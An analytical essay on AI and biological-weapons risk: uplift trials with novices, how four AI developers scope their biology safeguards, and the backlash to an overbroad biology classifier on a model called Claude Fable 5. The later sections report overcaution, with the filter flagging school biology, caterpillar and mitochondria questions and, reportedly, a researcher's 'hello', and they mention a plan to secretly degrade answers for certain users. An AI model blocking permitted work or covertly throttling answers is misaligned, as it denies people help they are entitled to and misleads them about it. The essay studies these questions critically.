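Of the 60 who asked for materials, 31 made a wrong choice at the desk and 17 failed afterwards. The success rate of the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of the 21% that the original coding implied. The rate for people in general may be lower, because those who chose correctly were probably also better at lab work. Still, a large share of the failures came from bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

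Production is still a likely bottleneck for novices, because most lists of stages count the choice of materials as part of production. But the reason it is a bottleneck changes. Peppin and colleagues, like many others, drew some reassurance from the equipment and skill that the later stages require. Mistakes that people make at a desk because a chatbot misled them offer no such reassurance, since a better chatbot would give the right answer. A developer that concentrates its safeguards on laboratory work therefore has to cover decisions about materials and methods as well as manual technique. A filter that covered only advice on how to handle cells and liquids would miss the step at which more people failed.

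### Novices improve much more at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) complements the laboratory trial by testing work done at a computer. Its 57 novice participants worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions and exercises. Some could use several AI models, while others could use only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

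Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices got roughly three and a half times as many answers right with AI. Among laboratory tasks, AI seemed to help most with cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, an odds ratio of about 1.8. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

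Supporters of concentrated coverage can read this as confirmation that AI's help with information does little for an attacker while lab work remains hard. But their argument also requires that attackers would have managed the information stages without AI, and Zhang's internet-only group got about 95% of its questions wrong. The novices were far from an 80% chance of success on those tasks, so the 1/p limit leaves a lot of room for AI to help.

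The 5% is limited evidence because the test writers chose questions that are difficult even for specialists, and several tests gave credit only to people who picked out every correct statement in a list. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts working without AI scored 22%. An attacker would not need to answer most of these questions. Still, the study undermines the assumption that a novice can easily find and use anything that is on the internet.

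In one long virology problem, the organisers gave both groups the scientific paper on which the problem was based, and AI's advantage disappeared, with the internet group averaging 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because participants no longer had to search the literature and only had to interpret one article. That explanation is plausible, although some refusals by the models and a mistake in the instructions make the exercise hard to interpret. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio also stresses how hard searching can be, contrasting a synthesised answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". Across all the tests, however, Zhang and colleagues found signs that AI helped more by correcting major errors than by pointing people to sources.

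However, computer-based tasks can be part of production as well as planning. Several of Zhang's tests involve working out why an experiment failed or designing a laboratory procedure, and help with either is help with production. Large gains on computer-based tasks are therefore not a reason to guard the laboratory stage less. If anything, they suggest that diagnosing problems and choosing what to do are becoming easier faster than the rest of laboratory work.

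### Planning trials since 2024

Researchers have tested attack planning in separate experiments, in which participants write a plan and specialists mark it. The early ones, including the RAND and OpenAI studies, found that AI helped little. In OpenAI's study, AI raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25.

| Trial | Participants | Effect of AI on planning scores |
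|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Novices | 2.53 times the score without AI |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

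The later results show much greater uplift than those from 2024. Zhang and colleagues note that the uplift Anthropic found in its trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to current models.

The 2.53-fold improvement in scores with Opus 4 was possible only because the volunteers without AI scored no more than 40% of full marks. These volunteers evidently did not find planning easy, and even the best plans in Anthropic's trials contained serious mistakes. The biologists with Mythos Preview also produced no plan that the reviewers considered fully viable. If both novices and specialists struggle to write a workable plan, planning may be a second bottleneck, contrary to the usual description of it as a stage that does not limit attackers.

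These results also have a less worrying interpretation. The mark for a written plan doesn't measure the probability of getting through the planning stage, and nobody can check it against what would happen if someone carried out the plan. Reviewers who look for every weakness in an ambitious plan may fail one that would be good enough for a cruder attack. Real planners also have months to correct their mistakes, while volunteers have hours or days. And Anthropic was marking work done with its own product, using criteria it has only partly published. The trials show fairly clearly that recent models improve plans, but we can only guess how often a bad plan stops attackers who don't have AI.

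### The tacit-knowledge argument

The belief that hands-on work is the main obstacle long predates chatbots. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, compared the American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones, including those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argued that to produce a working weapon, programmes needed not only money, materials and written procedures but also skills built up over years, and managers who let specialists work together and pass those skills on. Secrecy made this harder, because teams kept apart to avoid discovery could not easily learn from each other. *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), by James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, also treated this kind of tacit knowledge as an important barrier, while considering how new technology might erode it.

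Aum Shinrikyo is the most relevant case because it was not a state. It had money, years of preparation and members with scientific training, and its biological efforts still failed. This suggests that a science degree and an internet connection are far from enough.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history is weaker evidence that hands-on work is the bottleneck than its users often recognise. Much of what she describes is a failure of organisation, which matters at every stage from planning to release, so her cases better support the view that the whole chain is hard than the view that bench technique is the main difficulty. A group that fails because its specialists don't coordinate might benefit from the planning advice that an AI could still give if safeguards covered only the hardest stages. There are also only a handful of cases, and the states involved wanted reliable weapons in quantity, which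 is a more demanding aim than a single attack. The rarity of attacks isn't better evidence, because it may have more to do with motive than with skill. David Manheim, a risk researcher, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND disputed the argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argued that safety assessments wrongly treat the necessary skills as impossible to put into words. They pointed out that people without formal training have completed difficult technical projects from written sources, and that scientists routinely write down the details that make a procedure work. They then checked whether AI models available in 2024 could describe what success requires, and concluded that the models could accurately guide a user through a demanding laboratory process.

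Their reply shows that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be written down, but not that a novice can act on it. Hong and colleagues later tested that with real people, and the results were discouraging. A cookery book can describe exactly how finished dough should feel, but a beginner will still have to make several bad loaves before the description means anything to them.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, take a more useful approach by looking at how long each kind of skill takes to learn. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Following a procedure from start to finish and recognising common failures take weeks to months, adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an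 undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the idea of a single tacit-knowledge barrier mixes up routine skills, which a determined amateur can acquire, with expert judgement, which is a real obstacle but often isn't needed.

Hong's trial partly supports them. The team had expected cell culture to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without one. But about 94% of the participants had not completed the full sequence after as many as 156 hours in a well-stocked laboratory. Some of that was bad luck with the desk decision about materials, and some participants would no doubt have finished with more time, but "weeks" looks optimistic for anything beyond the individual techniques.

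Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because people learn physical skills better by watching than by reading. So some of the help novices get with hands-on work comes from sources that AI developers' safeguards can't restrict.

### People who already have the skills

All of the evidence for a laboratory bottleneck concerns novices. METR states that the trial addressed only one threat, a beginner who uses AI to do bench work they couldn't otherwise do, and that studies of expert teams working on new designs would be much harder to run. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI uplift for trained biologists.

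People who do this kind of hands-on work for a living have already passed the stage at which most novices fail. Their bottleneck may be a neighbouring field they never studied, the design of what they would make, or the practical planning of an operation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge such gaps. A safeguard built around the novice's bottleneck would hinder these people least, and even a small number of them can account for much of the remaining risk, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

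Trained people may also benefit more from AI during hands-on lab work. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, which novices often can't do. In their trial, participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to check. The OpenAI study weakly supports this, since its experts gained more than its students. But experts have less room to improve on tasks they can already do, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

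For skilled people, AI might make a difference soonest in design. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether seven AI models, working as agents that carry out tasks on a computer, could choose and run the specialised software that biologists use for design. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which program suited a given function, but they did worse when the question described a realistic project, and most could not run the programs with complete consistency. More detailed biological instructions did not reliably improve the results. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make such tools usable by people who lack the expertise to run them, and that researchers should now test the agents' design abilities directly. The results so far suggest that a barrier is weakening, but they don't show that it has gone.

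### Newer models

The models in Hong's trial date from mid-2025 and were already becoming outdated before the eight weeks ended. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. According to the Hindustan Times article, novices using AI scored 28% on the troubleshooting test that experts found so difficult, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

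Better advice at the desk might have roughly doubled the number of people who completed the DNA-joining task. If all 60 people who asked for materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is close to a best case, because it assumes that the people who chose wrongly were as good with their hands as those who chose correctly. Those 25 would also still have had to complete the other two core tasks.

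The newer models' scores don't show how much those models would help someone working in a laboratory. The main lesson of the trial was that models which outperformed experts on tests gave novices little measurable help with lab work, and the finding that 2026 models give better advice is again based only on their answers. Repeating the trial with current models, preferably including some participants with training, would settle the matter. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing such studies as future work.

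Evidence about the bottleneck will probably always lag behind the newest models. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running. METR proposes such trials about twice a year and recommends that companies build their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. If a result is alarming, a company can tighten the filters on a model it still controls. It can't do this for a model whose files anyone can download, so a mistake about the bottleneck can't be corrected for those models.

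## Which stages do AI developers' biological safeguards cover?

AI companies have had to decide what their filters block before anyone has established which stages of an attack are hardest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Four of them, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have each made a different choice about what to block.

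xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists the stages that the maker of the Grok models wanted to guard, while the later xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists none. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains which kinds of help the company most wanted to prevent. In OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company describes where its models stop giving detail. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines how much harm a model must make possible before it needs special safeguards.

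| Policy | Ideas and planning | Laboratory work | Main limit on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Covered, as the first of five listed steps | Covered, as a listed step | Topic and level of detail |
| xAI, June 2026 | No stages listed | No stages listed | Intent that the user shows |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Covered, with less assurance where a short exchange is enough | Covered | Length of the help |
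| OpenAI, June 2025 | General answers to dual-use questions | General answers, without detailed steps or troubleshooting | Level of detail |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | In scope | In scope | Severity of the harm |

### A list of bottlenecks that starts with planning

In both of its frameworks, xAI says its strategy is to find the critical steps in an attack, "commonly referred to as bottlenecks", and put several layers of safeguards on them. But the list it published in August 2025 covered stages from the first ideas through acquisition to laboratory work, under five headings: Planning, Circumvention (getting round controls on supplies), Materials, Theory and Methods. Release had no heading of its own, although xAI applied heightened safeguards to any request for step-by-step instructions for mass violence.

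If nearly every stage is a bottleneck, the term doesn't distinguish the hardest stages from the rest. xAI drew up the list with several expert organisations, including SecureBio and RAND, and they are unlikely to have thought that one attacker would be most likely to fail at all five steps. They may have had different attackers in mind, in which case guarding each one's bottleneck would mean guarding most of the chain. Or xAI may use "bottleneck" for any step where refusing help would slow an attacker down, but it doesn't say which explanation is right.

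The August 2025 policy was narrow in other ways. xAI restricted only "detailed information or substantial assistance", and it filtered for what it called narrow topics. Its models would presumably still have answered a general question about how scientists plan an experiment, so the policy covered nearly every stage of an attack, but only for a small part of biology.

xAI also set a measurable limit. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions on an internal test. How much protection this gave depends on which questions got through. If the failures were scattered at random, a person who needed answers to ten restricted questions, and asked each of them once, would have almost no chance of getting all ten. But an average can hide a gap at one stage. If planning questions made up a fifth of the test, a model could answer nearly a quarter of them, refuse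 everything else and still pass. A separate limit for each stage would have shown such a gap. The test included harmless questions too, but xAI set no limit on how many of those a model could refuse.

The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither the list nor the 1-in-20 limit. xAI kept the passage about bottlenecks almost word for word, but its heightened safeguards now apply to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 the test was whether a request posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale harm. A person can reveal bad intent at any stage, so in one sense the new test covers the whole chain. But it works best on people who say what they want. An attacker's question about planning often looks the same as a student's, and neither has to give a reason for asking. Under the new framework, models should also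 decline requests that show clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity", which, taken literally, would rule out help with much of microbiology.

xAI still runs filters on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and it may still use the five steps internally. It gives no reason for removing them. One plausible reason is secrecy, since a public list of the most heavily guarded steps also tells attackers which steps matter most. Anthropic withholds the details of its own threat models, and says that it removed information from its safeguards report that could help attackers. The cost of this caution is that outsiders can no longer check whether xAI's "bottlenecks" include planning.

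### Months of help or one good plan

The safeguards Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were aimed mainly at blocking prolonged help, a limit that the four dimensions of stage, topic, detail and user don't capture. Anthropic applied them after it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy biological weapons.

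Anthropic interpreted its duty as finding the most likely routes by which AI could help such people and putting significant obstacles on those routes. It considered a stricter interpretation, which would require it to guard every route, including very unlikely ones, but rejected it because the drawbacks of such restrictive measures would be out of proportion to the benefit. This reasoning is close to the general argument for concentrated coverage, except that Anthropic was choosing between whole routes to an attack rather than between the stages of one.

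Anthropic made this choice because it expected the most serious weapons projects to last weeks or months, during which a non-expert would run into repeated problems and need answers to dozens of questions. Such a person needs dependable access to the model, so a safeguard can stop them even if it occasionally lets a dangerous answer through. Anthropic announced that the new protections targeted extended, end-to-end work beyond what people could do without language models. They were not meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a well-known chemical.

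The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives this reasoning some support. Eight weeks of help from unfiltered models made little measurable difference, so an afternoon of help would probably make even less. Anthropic adds that a narrow filter may also be harder to defeat in practice, because it blocks few legitimate users and they can apply for exceptions, so fewer people have a reason to look for ways past it.

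Anthropic's safeguards are weakest at the planning stage. Anthropic acknowledges that non-experts might use a model briefly to make a plan that helps them a great deal, then carry it out over a longer period without AI. It says it can't judge with confidence how likely this is, and it "provisionally excluded" such cases from its main analysis. It also concedes that its protection is lower where a small amount of guidance is enough. It set these cases aside because it thinks an attacker with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from a short conversation. That is probably true, but a short conversation can still be dangerous even if continuing advice is worse.

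The advice that changes an attacker's bottleneck may also be among the shortest. Telling the amateur baker to make a single-tier cake takes one sentence. Anthropic's evidence of uplift also comes partly from short periods of help. In one trial described in the same report, novices had up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan. A trial of that length can show that AI improves plans quickly, but not whether attackers need months of guidance.

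The gap lies more in how reliably the safeguards have been shown to work than in what they are meant to cover. Anthropic says its classifiers aim to block every use of concern, including those that take only a short exchange. In automated tests before release, they blocked 64.6% of items from the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, 72.3% from a test of practical virology, and 100% from Anthropic's own biology uplift trial. If the last set came from the planning exercise, as it probably did, the classifiers blocked requests for complete plans more reliably than separate technical questions.

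A small failure rate matters more at the planning stage than in laboratory work. If a filter stops 95% of dangerous answers, someone who needs 40 of them and asks for each one once will get about two, which is nearly useless. But someone who needs only one good plan has a one-in-twenty chance of getting it on the first request. If a plan alone gives substantial uplift, the filter for planning has to be more reliable per answer than the filter for laboratory work, and concentrating safeguards on laboratory work does the opposite. How serious this is depends on how much a plan helps someone who has to do everything else without AI, which Anthropic's report does not measure.

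### General explanations and working instructions

OpenAI divides requests mainly by level of detail. It trains its models to refuse requests that are explicitly harmful or would enable someone to make a biological weapon. For dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, OpenAI allows general explanations but withholds "actionable steps". It names detailed step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting as risky, and says its default for the public deliberately errs on the side of caution. A student whose virology experiment keeps failing might therefore be told the common causes of such failures but get no help diagnosing her own experiment.

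NTI's *Risky Business* describes how OpenAI sorted content into three colours for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The system immediately blocked red content, which meant direct requests for help with weapons work that had no legitimate purpose. Yellow content could be dangerous but also had scientific uses, and usually got only a general answer. Green content was basic scientific explanations. A question about planning could be any of the three colours, depending on how openly it concerned a weapon and how specific an answer it needed.

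In practice, though, this rule restricts the later stages more than the early ones, because people working at a bench need exact instructions and diagnoses, whereas much of what they need at the idea stage is general. OpenAI's policy is therefore probably the nearest of the four to concentrated coverage, even though it doesn't mention bottlenecks. It still covers detailed attack plans, because OpenAI tells its models not to give detailed, actionable steps for creating, obtaining, magnifying or deploying biological weapons, and such plans would contain those steps. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, treats helping to create biological weapons as a red line. Neither customers nor the businesses that build products on its models can switch off this rule.

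Under the policy, OpenAI also relies less than it did before on the difficulty of laboratory work. In 2024 it cited the need for hands-on skill as one reason its o1 model posed only a limited risk. By June 2025 it said that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier but not an absolute one, and that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

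Limiting the detail in answers protects best against novices. OpenAI wants its answers to support "expert understanding" while leaving out the detail a novice would need. But expert attackers can use those answers too, and may need only a general explanation. OpenAI lists help for highly skilled attackers among the risks. Its approach makes more sense if most of the added risk comes from novices than if a few specialists account for much of it.

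OpenAI partly deals with this by using safeguards that differ in scope. Its models give general explanations but refuse to give instructions, while its monitoring covers suspicious biology-related activity in general. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which describes its September 2026 model, users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk get a more cautious model that refuses a broader range of dual-use requests. This would bring the restrictions on flagged users closer to covering every stage of an attack and leave everyone else with narrower ones. The compromise is sensible as long as the flags are accurate, but an attacker who hasn't been flagged still gets the general explanations, and a scientist flagged by mistake loses help with more of her work.

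### A threshold for harm

Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, doesn't divide an attack into stages. It covers the risk that a model assists in the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, from the first plans to the release. It narrows its scope only by the severity of the harm. The strictest requirements for these weapons apply once a model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In the April version, the company added a lower level for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

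Google DeepMind sets its main threshold by identifying the most foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to contribute to them. Help with one stage can make help with another more useful, as in the worked example, so a developer that tested each stage separately and added up the results would underestimate the danger. Modelling the whole path could avoid this error, but the result would only be accurate if the estimates behind it were good. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its estimates of harm as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical or experimental data.

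A threshold determines when a model needs safeguards, but not which questions they should block. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a four-step process of threat modelling, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, but doesn't list restricted topics or stages. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether Gemini treats planning questions more leniently than laboratory ones. The strictest requirements also may not have applied yet. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that no model had reached the critical threshold, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). The company says it may add safeguards before a model reaches that threshold, but the framework's broad scope doesn't show that Google currently blocks help at every stage.

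### Does public information need a guard?

Most of these companies have accepted some version of the argument that refusing to provide a fact is pointless if any search engine would find it in seconds, because the model adds no uplift. In 2025 xAI reserved the right to answer otherwise restricted requests if they covered information that was "readily and easily available, including by an internet search". Anthropic's safeguards did not aim to cover single facts that are commonly available. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a 2024 study of biologists and students, compared the model's help with what people could find on the internet.

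The argument is sound for a single, well-known fact. A refusal would inconvenience students and journalists, and would delay an attacker by a few seconds. The argument is weaker when a request needs many public facts, because the person also has to know which ones matter, find them, recognise the wrong ones and put the rest together. Doing this for someone helps them even if every fact is public.

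Small errors compound like the stages of an attack. Suppose a task depends on 20 public facts, and a novice gets each one right 95% of the time. The novice gets all 20 right only about 36% of the time. Perfect help with any one fact could multiply the chance of success by at most 1.05, but perfect help with all 20 could multiply it by about 2.8. These invented numbers assume that the novice never notices a mistake, but 95% may be generous for difficult questions, given how badly the internet-only novices did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

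xAI's 2025 framework contained both sides of this dispute. While exempting public information, xAI warned that AI could "automate knowledge compilation" and so help attackers overcome bottlenecks quickly. The two positions are compatible if the exemption covers only separate facts, but xAI didn't limit it in that way. The exemption is missing from the 2026 framework, which repeats the warning. Anthropic drew the clearer line, between a single common fact and a long chain of information that moves a project forward. That line is hard for a filter to apply if it judges one message at a time, because the chain may appear only over several conversations, and a developer then has to rely on monitoring.

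A good objection to treating assembly as dangerous in itself is that chatbots select and organise information in nearly every useful answer, as do textbooks and review articles. A company that blocked all assembled information on a dual-use subject would have to stop teaching the subject. A more practical test is whether a comparable explanation already exists in one place. If it does, the model has saved the user little more than the time needed to find it. If the model has picked out relevant pieces from scattered sources and fitted them to the user's circumstances, the fact that each piece was public is a poor guide to the uplift. Zhang's long virology problem weakly supports this test, because AI's advantage on it disappeared once both groups had the relevant paper.

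The argument also depends on what counts as already available. Anthropic measured added harm against the tools attackers had in 2023. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by measuring uplift against a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as AI improves. But when Google DeepMind decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards.

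This is a reasonable way to estimate what one more release adds, but it is flawed as a rule for a whole industry, because two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's as a reason to leave its own unguarded. Google DeepMind recognises part of the problem and says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. A fixed baseline is safer for deciding which stages to cover, because otherwise every poorly safeguarded model on the market would become part of the "public information" that justifies weakening the next one's safeguards.

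### Does anyone follow either strategy strictly?

On paper, all four policies fall between covering only the hardest stages of a biological attack and covering every stage. xAI's list included planning, Anthropic's classifiers aim to block short exchanges as well as long ones, OpenAI refuses explicit weapons requests at any stage, and Google DeepMind's scope runs from development to execution. But each company still allows some help that an attacker could use early on, whether as general science, common facts or answers to requests that show no bad intent.

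xAI came closest to pure weakest-link reasoning when it discussed nuclear weapons. In 2025 xAI judged that its models did not substantially increase the likelihood of nuclear misuse, partly because strict controls on nuclear material meant that nobody could act on any relevant information the models gave. Here the bottleneck is a physical substance that governments guard closely, and a chatbot can't supply it. Biology has no single barrier that is so well guarded, which may be why xAI reached a different conclusion there.

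The companies agree most about requests that openly concern a weapon. Refusing these at every stage does almost no harm to science, because hardly any legitimate user phrases a question that way. The companies disagree about questions with no stated purpose, such as a request to compare research approaches, summarise a dual-use literature or explain why an organism behaves as it does. Covering such questions at every stage could remove some planning help that current policies allow, but it would also affect a large part of ordinary biology.

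Models don't always treat those questions as developers' written policies describe. OpenAI states that its released models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, and a classifier can block more or less than its designers intended. Anthropic took a narrow approach in 2025 but blocked almost all biology with a later model, Claude Fable 5.

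## What happened when one developer blocked almost all biology?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and had extra safeguards, including a new safety classifier that flagged most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic explained at the launch that an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead, and that the user saw a notice about the switch.

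So a "blocked" biology question usually still got an answer. But in software that other companies had built on the model, a flagged question got an outright refusal unless the company had set up a fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

### Why the narrow filter no longer seemed enough

Until then, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it doubted this was still enough because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, it asked its newest models to predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The models did better than specialised software, although nobody had trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

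In its *System Card* (2026), a report on the two models' capabilities and risks, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help make known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to make new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

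The change of attacker matters more for the choice of strategy than the change of model. In 2025 Anthropic had worried mainly about people with a basic scientific education, who would need months of help. A well-funded programme already has laboratories and technicians. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If that is right, the bottleneck for these attackers is expert judgement, and a developer most needs to withhold the sort of advice that ordinary biologists want every day. Anthropic's reasoning is similar to the bottleneck strategy, though the company doesn't say it is applying that strategy, and it led to a much broader filter.

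A narrower filter would have required judging what each user intended. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months after the launch, says this is often difficult. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can also make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic says building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so it launched with "almost all biology queries blocked" and expected many false positives.

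### What users ran into

Anthropic's safeguards caught harmless questions right away. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch brought a response from the weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Claude also switched models when asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online, a question more about people and the internet than about biology.

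Three days after the launch, Anthropic disabled both models because of a US government export-control order. Complaints resumed when access returned at the beginning of July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes screenshots of flagged questions about caterpillars and about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Although the headline uses the word "refuses", the user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer, along with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message.

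Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, told the Wall Street Journal that Fable would not answer any query from him, even the word "hello" (Mint carried the report as *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*). He suspected the cause was his chat history, which included biological topics. When the model came back in July, he posted a screenshot of it failing to answer a request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research.

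This is one scientist's experience, and his explanation was a guess, though a plausible one. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its stored memory of the user, files and search results. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. A biologist drafting an email or a budget could therefore lose access to Fable because the model had also read something about her research.

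Some of the anger in June was about Anthropic's plan to secretly make Fable's answers worse when users seemed to be developing advanced AI models. This resembled the throttling that the Frontier Model Forum had warned could mislead legitimate users. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic gave up the secrecy the day after the launch and switched to a visible fallback. Because the anger wasn't all about biology, the strength of the backlash is a poor measure of how much the biology filter hindered scientists.

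### Fewer than 5% of sessions

Anthropic said at the launch that Fable's safeguards triggered, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about biology. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the filter flagged 90% of those, while other safeguards flagged 1% of the remaining sessions, the overall rate would be about 3.7%. That is below 5%, even though users would lose the better model in 90% of biology sessions.

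These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. A company can use an average over all users to see how many of its customers will notice a filter. Measuring how much the filter hinders science requires the rate among biologists, which Anthropic didn't give in the launch announcement. Counting sessions also hides how much of each one a user loses, because a long conversation with one flagged message counts the same as a conversation in which every message is flagged.

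How much a user loses from each fallback also depends on the question. Opus 4.8 can explain protein well, so a pupil who asks about it loses almost nothing. Researchers probably lose much more. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers also said Mythos 5 made parts of their work around ten times faster. These are a company's claims about its own product, but if they are even roughly right, the silly examples that spread online were the filter's least harmful mistakes.

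### Compared with what?

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the broad filter by arguing that Anthropic would otherwise have held Fable back, so in practice users would have been sent to Opus 100% of the time instead of 5%.

This argument is convincing for a programmer or an accountant, who got a better model for nearly everything. Even biologists were mostly no worse off than with a delay, since they would have used Opus either way. Anthropic announced the improved filter about eight weeks after the launch. If it had delayed the launch until then, nobody would have had Fable during those weeks, although it was unavailable to everyone for nearly three of them anyway.

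But this defence works only if the old narrow filter was inadequate. If it was good enough, Anthropic could have launched with it and avoided the broad block on biology. Outsiders can't check whether it was, because that depends on how much uplift the model would give a well-resourced attacker, and Anthropic's own assessment was uncertain. The defence also gets weaker with time, since saving a few weeks can justify a crude filter in June but not the same restrictions indefinitely.

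### How Anthropic narrowed the filter

According to the August announcement, Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. It wants to block the first two. It also deliberately blocks part of the third group as a safety margin, in case the classifier has mistaken a dangerous request for a harmless one. At launch, this margin was so wide that Anthropic also blocked school biology.

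A developer can shrink such a margin by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier then misses more of the dangerous requests. The developer can also improve the classifier so that fewer requests are hard to judge, which Anthropic says it did.

Anthropic first added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the classifier's written rules, which it calls a constitution. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier on them and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85%.

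The improvement mainly helps students, healthcare professionals with clinical questions, and people who want to understand a lab result or a symptom. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some users still found the filter too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one who joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

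### What the 85% leaves out

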